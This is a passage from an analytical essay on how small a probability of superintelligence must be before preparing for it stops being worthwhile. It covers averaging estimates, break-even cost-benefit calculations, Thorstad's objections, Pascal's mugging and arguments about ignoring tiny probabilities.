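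Any new argument for a low estimate might be flawed too, so Ord and colleagues agree that some doubt always remains, but independent arguments reduce it. Suppose two separate arguments each support a risk of 0.1% and each has a 10% chance of failing. Both then fail only 1% of the time. If the risk is 10% when the arguments fail, the total risk falls from 1.09% with one argument to about 0.2% with two. This works only if the arguments are independent. Five essays that all rely on the limits of today's language models would fail together if researchers overcame those limits.

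### Averaging estimates that are far apart

People who can't decide between two estimates often average them, and the method matters a great deal when the estimates are far apart. Suppose one estimate of a risk is 0.1%, another is 10%, and both seem equally credible. Their arithmetic mean is 5.05%, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1%. The arithmetic mean is about five times as high, even though both methods give the estimates equal weight.

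The arithmetic mean is correct when the numbers come from two rival accounts of the world, one of which is true. Suppose two urns each hold a thousand balls, with one red ball in the first and a hundred in the second. If a coin toss decides which urn a ball is drawn from, the chance of drawing red is 5.05%, the average of 0.1% and 10%. This is Ord and colleagues' formula with P(A) at 50%, and it fits disputes in which one side thinks superintelligence is a fantasy and the other thinks engineers are well on the way to building it.

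The geometric mean makes more sense when both numbers are rough estimates of the same quantity. If two people reason from the same evidence and tend to be wrong by some multiple, one too high and the other too low, the geometric mean roughly cancels their errors. But a single extreme sceptic can lower it almost without limit. If one estimate is 10% and the other falls from 0.1% to one in a billion, the geometric mean drops from 1% to 0.001%, while the arithmetic mean only moves from 5.05% to 5%. If anyone's estimate is zero, the geometric mean is zero, no matter how high the other estimates are.

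The arithmetic mean has the reverse drawback of being sensitive to a few high numbers. If nine people say 0.1% and a tenth says 10%, the arithmetic mean is 1.09%, the geometric mean is about 0.16% and the median is 0.1%. The tenth person may be the only one who has understood the danger, or may have answered carelessly. We can't work out which from the estimates alone, so someone has to read the reasons behind them.

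Most surveys publish the median, and some evidence supports this. On the near-term questions in the 2022 tournament, where forecasters' separate mistakes can cancel, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that pooling forecasts helps with existential risk, because forecasters may share the same biases and none has a reliable basis for a number.

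A median also doesn't show how worried the more worried half of a group is. The AI experts' median would have been 3% whether a quarter of them had answered above 12% or above 60%, but a government that thought the most worried experts might be right would want to know which. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a related problem with a single forecaster's estimate. Someone torn between 0.1% and 10% gets the best expected score by reporting the arithmetic mean, 5.05%, even if she thinks of the risk as more like 1%. Two forecasters with the same doubts could therefore publish estimates that differ by a factor of five, and a reader who saw only the estimates would think they disagreed.

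## How low must the probability be before preparing stops being worth it?

The break-even probability for a preparation is the probability of superintelligence above which the preparation is worth its cost. A cheap and effective preparation can be worth having whether the chance of superintelligence is 0.1% or 10%, so someone unsure between those estimates may not have to choose. An expensive preparation that does little may not be worth having even at 50%.

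Let p be the probability that superintelligence arrives, q the probability that it causes a catastrophe if it does, and V the size of the loss in money. Without any preparation, the expected loss is pqV. A programme that costs C and removes a share r of the risk has an expected benefit of pqrV, so it pays if

pqrV > C

Dividing both sides by qrV gives the break-even probability:

p = C / (qrV)

Suppose the US government is considering a $10 billion programme of safety research. It gives superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 5% chance of killing everyone in the country. It expects the programme to remove 1% of that risk. These inputs are invented, but US agencies do value preventing one death at about $10 million, which they estimate mainly from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. This is equivalent to 10,000 people each paying $1,000 to avoid a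 1-in-10,000 risk of death, which would prevent one death on average. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans come to $3,300 trillion.

The expected benefit is then 5% × 5% × 1% × $3,300 trillion, or $82.5 billion, and the break-even p is about 0.6%. Someone whose estimate of p is one-eighth of the government's should still support the programme. But if the research removed only 0.1% of the risk, the benefit would fall to $8.25 billion and the break-even p would rise to about 6%. The government should then reject the programme, even with the same estimate of p. Doubt about whether the research helps therefore matters as much as doubt about superintelligence.

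| Break-even p for the $10 billion programme | Removes 1% of the risk | Removes 0.1% | Removes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe 50% likely if superintelligence arrives | 0.06% | 0.6% | 6% |
| Catastrophe 5% likely | 0.6% | 6% | 61% |
| Catastrophe 1% likely | 3% | 30% | never pays |

Someone who gave superintelligence a 1% chance would fund the programme in three of these nine cases, and someone who gave it 50% would fund it in seven.

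People also have to judge q and r together, because research may help least where the danger is greatest. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. In one, superintelligence has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe and no research can help. In the other, the chance is 10% and the programme removes 2% of it. The average chance of catastrophe is 50% and the average share removed is 1%, which multiply to a reduction of 0.5 percentage points. But the programme removes nothing in the first case and 0.2 percentage points in the second, so the average reduction is 0.1 percentage points, a fifth of what multiplying the averages gives.

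The example omits discounting, the practice of valuing future benefits less than present ones. At 7% a year, $82.5 billion of benefit is worth about $42 billion if it comes in ten years and $11 billion if it comes in thirty, barely more than the cost. The example also leaves out better uses of the money and any benefits lost if the programme slows AI down. It assumes that spending now is better than spending later, and that expected value is a sound guide when probabilities are tiny, which some philosophers deny.

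### Published calculations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this kind of cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They propose a package for the US government that includes vaccines, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

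With a world population below 9 billion, such an event would kill at least five-ninths of humanity. Cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this at 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so the package's benefits exceed its cost even if future generations are given no weight. With the assumptions they consider more realistic (a cut of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is over twenty times the cost.

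The cut of 0.1 percentage points is their own judgement. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, which it may be, but they don't derive the figure from evidence about each measure. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they list, and most of the rest is for pandemics. On their cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The same assumptions raise the break-even p in the invented example from 0.6% to about 3%.

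The break-even probability also depends on who pays. If Sweden, with about 10 million people, paid for the $10 billion programme alone and counted only Swedish lives, p would have to exceed 20%. Shulman and Thornley point out that a coalition could afford measures too expensive even for the United States.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what share of its income a society should spend on reducing that risk. He starts with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000).

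In Jones's model, the danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. If society spends a share x of its income on safety during that period, the risk of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, which corresponds to pq above. φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and φ at a half, and assumes that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

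He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including values of δ₀ between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of them, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. With the other inputs at their usual values, spending stops being worthwhile in the model when δ₀ falls below about 0.24%. If q is 5%, that threshold corresponds to a p of just under 5%.

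These results, from Jones's draft of March 2025, are hard to reconcile with the draft's own value of life. At that value, removing a 1% risk entirely is worth $100,000 per person, so people should pay at most about 12% of GDP a year for ten years to do it. Yet the best amount in the model is 15.8% a year, which removes only a third of the risk. This is apparently because the model includes the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Including all ten years of cost would raise the cut-off from 0.24% to about 2.4%, so the best amount to spend at a 1% risk would be zero.

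Jones's more modest conclusion is easier to defend. In a chapter published later in 2025, he still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers. Over ten years, that costs about $8,500 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, the spending has to remove about a twelfth of it, which would require research two and a half times as effective as Jones's baseline assumes. If the risk is 0.1%, the spending has to remove 85% of it, which is much harder to believe. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

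*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches a still higher figure. Even at the 1% risk they associate with Yann LeCun, who gives one of the lowest estimates among AI experts, they find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year. But they assume that giving up this consumption would guarantee a good outcome, so r is 100%. Their figure is therefore the most that complete safety would be worth, and no one can offer complete safety.

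### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad questions both the probability of superintelligence and the size of the loss. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that people should have little confidence in an intelligence explosion that quickly makes AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect the growth to slow down.

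One reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Bottlenecks are another reason. If a tenth of a process can't become faster, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, however much the rest improves. There are also physical limits, since the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

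The history of computer chips supports both sides. Between 1971 and 2014, research on chips became eighteen times less productive, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because companies put far more money and people into the work. AI systems that could do research might increase the effort much further. Thorstad replies that even a slow decline in productivity becomes severe if it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will become thousands of times more intelligent than people within months, but a system could be much more capable than humans at almost everything with a far smaller gain in intelligence.

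Thorstad gives no number for p. A credence of 3% would be low by most people's standards, but it's five times the break-even in the invented example. The case for preparing weakens further if his argument also lowers q and r. If AI improves slowly, people have more time to react and rival systems have more time to emerge, so any one system is less likely to be able to take over. If powerful AI is also far away, today's safety research may not apply to it, just as safeguards for old rule-based programs would do little for modern neural networks. Suppose Thorstad's arguments persuade an official to lower p from 5% to 2%, q from 5% to 2% and r from 1% to 0.5%. None of these changes is drastic, but together they reduce the expected benefit from $82.5 billion to $6.6 billion, which is less than the programme costs.

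Some philosophers avoid this problem by counting everyone who might ever live. V then becomes so large that almost any p would justify almost any cost. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that this doesn't work if humanity faces a high risk of extinction every century. In his simplest model, each century of human existence has the value v and each carries the same risk of extinction, h. If humanity survives the present century, the expected value of that century and all later ones is

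V = v + (1 − h)v + (1 − h)²v + … = v/h

If h is the extinction risk per century and v is the value of one century, the expected value of the future, V, is v/h. That is five centuries' worth when h is 20% and 500 when h is 0.2%. A programme that removes a share r of this century's extinction risk lowers the probability of extinction by rh, so its value is rh × v/h, or rv. Removing a tenth of the risk is therefore worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because a higher risk means there is more to remove but also a shorter expected future to save.

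The result changes if the risk is high now but will later fall to a very low level. Thorstad considers this poorly supported, but giving it even a modest probability makes a large difference. If there is a 10% chance that the risk will drop to 0.01% per century after this one and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20%, V is worth about 1,000 centuries instead of five. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

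None of this affects the calculations that count only people alive today. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may still be valuable, and a tenth of a century of human life is worth far more than $10 billion. His model mainly undermines the claim that the future is so valuable that p hardly matters.

### Better uses of the money

Preparing can be worth more than it costs and still be a poor use of money if the money could do more good elsewhere. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding accepts that AI poses many serious risks. But he doubts that anyone has found the best way to reduce suffering, and he thinks other serious risks exist that nobody has considered. He wants more research into what altruists should work on. In an interview for Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad argued for working on poverty,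 disease and the rise of authoritarianism instead.

The formula can include this opportunity cost. If the best alternative produces k dollars of benefit for each dollar spent, the break-even becomes

p = kC / (qrV)

The safety research programme in the example returns $8.25 per dollar. If another programme returned $20 per dollar, the safety research would be the better choice only if p were above about 12%.

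For a donor who cares equally about people everywhere, counting lives is simpler. If superintelligence would kill all 8 billion people, the $10 billion programme saves 5% × 5% × 1% of them on average, which is 200,000 lives at $50,000 each. Suppose a health charity could save a life for $10,000 and could use all the money equally well. The donor should then choose the charity unless p is above 25%. This threshold is much higher than the 0.6% that was enough for the US government, even though the donor counts 24 times as many people, because the government was willing to pay $10 million per life and the donor can save one elsewhere for $10,000.

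The test is that strict only if the money would otherwise go to the charity. A government that cancels safety research may spend the $10 billion on something worse, and Shulman and Thornley argue that their package saves American lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental rules do. Vinding's point about unconsidered risks is a good reason to look for them, but nobody can move money to an alternative before identifying it.

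### The same probability multiplies the benefits

If superintelligence doesn't cause a catastrophe, it may bring enormous benefits. Call their value B. The expected value of its arrival is then

p × [(1 − q)B − qV]

The probability p multiplies both the possible benefits and the possible losses. A low estimate brings the total closer to zero, but it can't turn a net loss into a net gain. Someone who dismisses the danger because they think superintelligence is a fantasy can't also cite the diseases it would cure to justify taking risks to build it.

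The less likely superintelligence is, the weaker the case for accepting other harms to build it sooner. Suppose a politician wants to weaken safety rules to help a company build it sooner, and expects this to cause $10 billion of extra harm from ordinary cyberattacks. If the probability of superintelligence is 5%, the change has to bring at least $200 billion of benefit if superintelligence arrives to make up for that harm. If the probability is 0.5%, it has to bring at least $2 trillion.

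Thorstad makes a similar point about the hopes people have attached to the singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected it to end ageing, hunger and poverty. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to bring it about as soon as possible. Thorstad argues that people who doubt the singularity have less reason to pay to freeze their brains in the hope that a computer will one day revive them. They also have less reason to hurry to pass "windfall clauses", which would oblige AI companies to share extreme profits, though he still considers them important.

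The symmetry matters most for programmes that slow AI down. In the earlier example, the research reduced the expected loss by qrV, or $1.65 trillion, if superintelligence arrives. Suppose a different programme reduces the risk by the same amount but delays superintelligence by a year, and that superintelligence would have raised American output by 10% in that year. The delay would cost about $2.8 trillion, so no value of p would make the programme worthwhile, and a higher p would increase its expected net loss. People who disagree about such a delay should therefore argue about q, r and the benefits of superintelligence rather than p.

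The benefits of ordinary AI don't depend on the probability of superintelligence. If delaying superintelligence also held back medical software that doctors could use next year, that loss would be certain, while the reduction in risk would still depend on superintelligence arriving. A sceptic can therefore consistently oppose a general slowdown, but has much less reason to oppose rules that apply only to attempts to build superintelligence, since on the sceptic's own view very little would probably be lost.

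Economists have also estimated how much risk would be worth taking to build transformative AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that society should develop it only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%, even if it would raise economic growth to 30% a year. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), much larger risks are worth taking under an earlier model by Jones only if extra wealth remains unusually valuable to people as they get richer or AI greatly lengthens lives.

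Jones's 2025 assumptions help explain why wealth counts for so little. He values a person's remaining 40 years at about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 years of consumption for each year of life. In his formula for well-being, each extra dollar matters so much less than the last that even unlimited wealth would raise that figure only to 5.5. Ignoring discounting, a person should accept at most an 18% risk of death to become infinitely rich, because 82% of 5.5 is about 4.5. But if AI doubled her remaining years, she could accept a risk of up to 50% without becoming any richer. These limits apply to q, the risk of death if an attempt to build superintelligence succeeds, so someone who thinks success very unlikely still has to decide how large a q is acceptable.

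## Is there a probability so small that it may be ignored?

The break-even formula has no minimum probability. However small p is, a large enough loss V makes any preparation worth its cost. This causes little trouble if V includes only people alive today, because the loss can't exceed about 8 billion lives. If V has no upper limit, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance can determine what everyone should do. Many philosophers think there is an error in reasoning that leads to this conclusion, but they disagree about what the error is.

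### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is prudent because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any worldly cost. Eliezer Yudkowsky described a version with finite stakes in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows stand for repeated powers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes 7.6 trillion levels high. 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still.

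The obvious reply is that bigger threats are less believable. If a threat to kill n people always had a probability below 1/n, its expected toll would stay below one death no matter how large n became. But Yudkowsky pointed out that Solomonoff induction, a well-known rule for assigning probabilities, doesn't lower them that quickly. It halves the probability of a hypothesis with each binary digit added to its shortest description. A few symbols are enough to describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so the probability falls far more slowly than the number of victims rises. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that followed the rule strictly, which would let the mugger's threat outweigh everything else even though a person would dismiss it. He had no satisfactory solution.

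In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer. The mugger first promises to repay Pascal many times over for his wallet. Pascal refuses, because the more money a mugger promises, the less likely he is to have it. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Once Pascal has stated a probability and agreed not to lower it, the mugger only has to choose a large enough prize.

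### Ignoring tiny probabilities, or following them

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces this idea to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 as a solution to a puzzle now known as the St Petersburg game. The game offers a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. But someone who paid a million units to play would have only about a 1-in-500,000 chance of getting them back. Monton objects that people who follow expected value in such cases will very probably end up poor for no good reason. A player who ignored every probability below 1 in 1,000 would count only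 the first nine prizes and pay at most 9 units.

Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* develops another reason for ignoring tiny probabilities, based on our lack of evidence about them. Pascal has no evidence that could distinguish a chance of one in 10 quadrillion from one in 10 quintillion. But the mugger's final offer is worth 100 days at the first probability and a tenth of a day at the second, so Pascal's decision depends entirely on a distinction he can't make.

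*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every way of evaluating gambles with a tiny probability of an enormous payoff has an unwelcome consequence. In the paper's example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years with a probability of 99.8%. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, her ticket gives 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below 10⁻²¹, and she dies that night.

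Every trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas find only three ways to respond. On a "reckless" theory, the last ticket is better than the first, and more generally an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize is better than any certain good. On a "timid" theory, one of the trades is not an improvement, because at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

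Timidity and recklessness both have strange results. A timid theory can avoid recklessness by putting an upper limit on how much good there can be. But if enough good things had happened in distant galaxies long ago, the world would already be near that limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would have almost no value. A reckless person would swap any prize she had won in the St Petersburg game for a chance to play again, even though playing again can only give her another prize of the same kind. Beckstead and Thomas don't claim to have found an acceptable solution.

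Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) accepts recklessness, which he calls "fanaticism", on the grounds that the alternatives are worse. He argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to turn down attractive trade-offs and either rank similar gambles inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their choices may also depend on remote events that nobody can affect, such as those in ancient Egypt.

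Petra Kosonen finds that if a population's value is the sum of the value of the lives in it, avoiding fanaticism by putting an upper limit on value can favour options that are better for no one and worse for some people. She also argues that ignoring small probabilities helps with a separate problem by making it easier to deny that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, flourishing one. Arguments like these show that ignoring small probabilities has drawbacks, as does every alternative, but they don't settle where a threshold should be.

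### One risk or a hundred

A more practical defect of ignoring every outcome below some probability is that the result depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. Suppose an official ignores any risk below 0.1%, and superintelligence has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. She should then prepare. But suppose an adviser divides the 1% into 100 equally likely scenarios, according to which company builds the system, in which year, and how people lose control of it. Each scenario has a probability of 0.01%, so the official ignores all of them, although the total risk is still 1%. The same contradiction arises with any threshold between 0.01% and 1%, and with a lower one if the adviser divides the scenarios further.

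In an extreme case from Beckstead and Thomas, a person may live for any length of time between 0 and 1 year. Each exact length has a probability of zero, so a rule of ignoring small probabilities would exclude every outcome. Someone who wants an official to act on a 0.05% risk could also abuse the rule by combining that risk with enough others to bring the total above the 0.1% threshold.

Beckstead and Thomas offer a fix they call tail discounting. The official lists all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the ends of the list, except to break ties. With a threshold of 0.1%, she ignores the worst outcomes, up to a combined probability of 0.1%, and does the same with the best. How finely the adviser divides the risk no longer matters. If the 100 scenarios are the worst things that could happen, she ignores roughly the worst ten and still counts nine-tenths of the risk.

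The repaired rule still values equal benefits differently. If AI were the only risk of human extinction, a programme that lowered the risk from 0.2% to 0.1% would save 8 million lives on average, and so would one that lowered it from 0.1% to zero. The official would give the first programme full credit and the second almost none. But if nuclear war had a separate 0.1% chance of killing everyone, the two risks together would come to 0.2%, and eliminating the AI risk would get full credit. So the official can't dismiss a small risk from AI without first estimating every other danger that is just as bad.

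Tail discounting also doesn't rule out long shots that are only slightly more likely than the threshold. With Beckstead and Thomas's example threshold of 1 in 100,000, a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of a large enough prize still beats any certain good if value has no upper limit. Moving the threshold changes which long shots a person accepts, but some objectionable ones always remain.

### Infinite losses

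Treating every possibility as decisive is the opposite extreme from ignoring small probabilities. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy come close to it when they say that the "non-zero possibility" of early superintelligence favours preparing immediately. Yampolskiy also told Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, that even a small probability of existential risk has a large impact once multiplied by everyone affected. Calling extinction an infinite loss might seem to strengthen the argument, since any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, and the sceptic's low estimate would make no difference.

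If extinction is infinitely bad, a 50% chance of it has the same expected loss as a 0.001% chance. A programme that cut the risk from 10% to 1% would leave the expected loss infinite, so this calculation gives no reason to fund it. Every policy leaves some chance of extinction, so careful development, reckless development and a complete ban all have the same expected loss. Nor can we compare policies by subtracting one infinite loss from another, because the result is undefined. The same difficulty undermined Pascal's original argument. As Yudkowsky observed, there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and their infinite rewards cancel out.

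One possible repair is to compare the probabilities of the infinite loss first, and consider everything else only if those are equal. This correctly ranks a 1% chance of extinction as worse than a 2% chance of a minor loss and better than a 10% chance of extinction. But it leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. Governments would have to accept worldwide poverty to lower the probability of extinction by one part in 10²⁰. The same would apply to any other danger that might be infinitely bad, however far-fetched.

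Large finite losses don't have this effect. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that tiny odds, such as 0.000001%, would "break the formula every time" if a risk affected everyone in the world. But 0.000001% of 8 billion lives is 80 lives, which would justify a modest effort to remove the risk but would not outweigh measures that save thousands of people for the same money. At one in 10 quadrillion, the probability Pascal gave the mugger, the expected toll is less than a millionth of one death. If the calculation counts only people now alive, multiplying by the probability already makes remote risks small, so no separate threshold is needed. The formula breaks only if V includes an enormous number of future people. With enough of them, changing the chance of a good future by one part in 10³⁰ could seem more important than preventing terrible suffering today.

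### How improbable superintelligence would have to be

This question matters for superintelligence only if its probability is tiny. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), Yudkowsky complained that people hear about enormous stakes and assume they are being offered Pascal's wager. The wager fails because its probability is so small and because other gods would reward the opposite choice, not because its stakes are large. Large stakes don't make a probability small. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, which defends ignoring some probabilities, also objects to calling any argument about unlikely disasters a Pascal's mugging.

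Words can hide how large a probability is. *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), by Richard Rhodes, describes an exchange from early 1939 that the physicist Leo Szilard later recalled. Szilard worried that splitting uranium atoms might start a chain reaction and make a bomb possible. Enrico Fermi, who knew as much about neutrons as anyone, called this a "remote possibility". Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it, and that he would be alarmed if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds of dying. Experiments that spring showed that fission releases enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible.

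People still tell this story because Szilard's fear was justified, so it is not evidence that fears with a 10% probability usually come true. Rabi and Fermi agreed on the probability but disagreed about whether to ignore it, and Rabi's point would have been just as good if the experiments had failed. Someone who calls superintelligence a remote possibility and means 10% cannot use Monton's argument to justify ignoring it, because that argument concerns far smaller probabilities.

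Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, argues that even a very cautious estimate of the probability of superintelligence is high enough to warrant urgent research and precautions. He reasons that superintelligence is only a matter of time, that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He leaves open what form the research and precautions should take, since he is addressing people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all.

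An AI researcher who comments under the name fergusq rejected the 1%. Before looking at any evidence, he would give each decade a chance far below 1%, because superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades. He doesn't think recent progress raises that figure. In his view, today's language models can't recognise which abilities they lack and learn them efficiently, so superintelligence needs something else entirely. He also compared the present to 1843, when Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated hopes for Charles Babbage's planned computer. Computing had seemed to be advancing fast, but ENIAC, the first general-purpose digital computer, wasn't built until 1945.

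His starting point implies a very long wait. With a constant 1% chance per decade, there would still be an even chance that superintelligence would not exist after almost 700 years. With 0.1%, that would take about 7,000 years. He could reply that the chance is low now and will rise later, but he would need separate evidence for that claim about the present decade. David Mathers, another commenter, started from a 25% chance within a century, which is 2.5% per decade if spread evenly. He divided this by five for the coming decade and still considered the resulting 0.5% worth worrying about. Both answers depend largely on their starting points, neither of which comes from data.

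Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade when AI has surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts expect it soon than in other decades. He asked whether the present would rank among the hundred greatest periods of progress in computer science before superintelligence. If it would, and if each of those periods were equally likely to produce superintelligence, the chance that this one will would be 1%. But fergusq disputes that the periods are equally likely, because he thinks progress in this one is going in the wrong direction.

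Mathers suggested that fergusq should allow for being wrong about that. If fergusq is 95% sure that today's methods are irrelevant, and would give superintelligence a 20% chance within a decade if they weren't, that doubt alone contributes 1%. To bring it down to 0.1%, he would have to be 99.5% sure, which is a lot of confidence about a question on which researchers in his own field disagree. In reply, fergusq said that he judges arguments rather than the people who make them, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is a reasonable demand of someone who claims that superintelligence is coming, but it has less force against someone who claims only that a 1% chance can't be excluded.

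Waiting won't settle the dispute. Yarrow Bouchard objected in the same discussion that if a decade passed without superintelligence, someone who had given it a 2% chance could feel as vindicated as someone who had given it 0.002%. Such a decade would indeed be only 1.02 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one.

Other people accept a figure near 1% and deny that it matters much. In an earlier online discussion, one commenter argued that if all the scenarios in which early AGI rapidly gains large new capabilities had a combined probability of 1%, they would deserve little attention. He thought there were too many likelier problems for anyone to prepare for every 1% scenario. Another commenter replied that humanity would be in serious trouble if there were more than a few independent scenarios like this that ended in extinction. With fifty of them, the chance that at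 least one would happen is about 39%. To estimate what attention would cost, the second commenter calculated that a hundred times the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's budget at the time was $175 million, or 54 cents for each person in the United States.

The first commenter is right that a government can't give every 1% risk its full attention. But most people would stay at home if they had a 1% chance of a car crash on the way to work. Whether a 1% risk deserves "little attention" depends on how bad the outcome would be and what the attention would cost, which the break-even formula compares. A 1% threshold would also exclude most of the risks that governments now insure against.

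### The chance that one person makes a difference

Even if superintelligence is likely, any one person's chance of changing what happens may be small. The invented $10 billion research programme removes 1% of a 0.25% risk, so it has a 0.0025% chance, or 1 in 40,000, of preventing the catastrophe. If 10,000 researchers contribute equally, each has a 1 in 400 million chance of making the difference.

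| Probability | Size | Lives, on average, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives | 5% | – |
| It arrives and kills everyone | 0.25% | 20 million lost |
| The programme prevents this | 1 in 40,000 | 200,000 saved |
| One researcher makes the difference | 1 in 400 million | 20 saved |

Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would fund the programme but refuse to work on it. If all 10,000 researchers reasoned this way, there would be no programme and the 200,000 lives would be lost. This is the partition problem again, except that the effort is divided among people instead of the risk among scenarios. The same problem arises with precautions that one person repeats. If each car journey carries a 1-in-5-million risk of death, a driver with that threshold would never wear a seatbelt, even though her risk over 50,000 journeys would be about 1%. It makes more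 sense to apply a threshold, if there is one, to a whole programme or a lifetime's habit.

EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work to reduce the risk from superintelligence with voting. One vote almost never decides a national election, but few people regard voters as victims of a mugging. The comparison is good in that many small contributions add up to an outcome that somebody can control. It is weaker in that election results show how votes turn into victories, whereas nobody has observed how much a year of safety research lowers the risk.

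Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Conn that how much attention people give a risk should depend on how useful that attention would be, not on the size of the risk. fergusq similarly argued that even if superintelligence had a 1% chance of arriving within a decade, safety research would be a poor use of charitable money, because plenty of organisations already work on it and nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist. He may be wrong about the research, but his objection doesn't depend on the probability being tiny, so raising the estimate from 1% to 5% wouldn't answer it.

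An act with a very small chance of making a difference could do harm as well as good. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger with no magic powers asks for a pint in a pub, on the grounds that any everyday act has some minute chance of affecting humanity's whole future. That is probably true, but refusing him has such a chance too, and there is no reason to think that buying the pint is more likely to help than to harm. A researcher usually has some reason to think that her work will help, but that reason has to be fairly good, since safety research can also make AI systems more useful and so speed up their development. If her work were as likely to cause the catastrophe as to prevent it, the 20 lives in the table would fall to zero. If it had a 60% chance of reducing the risk and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount, she would save four lives on average.

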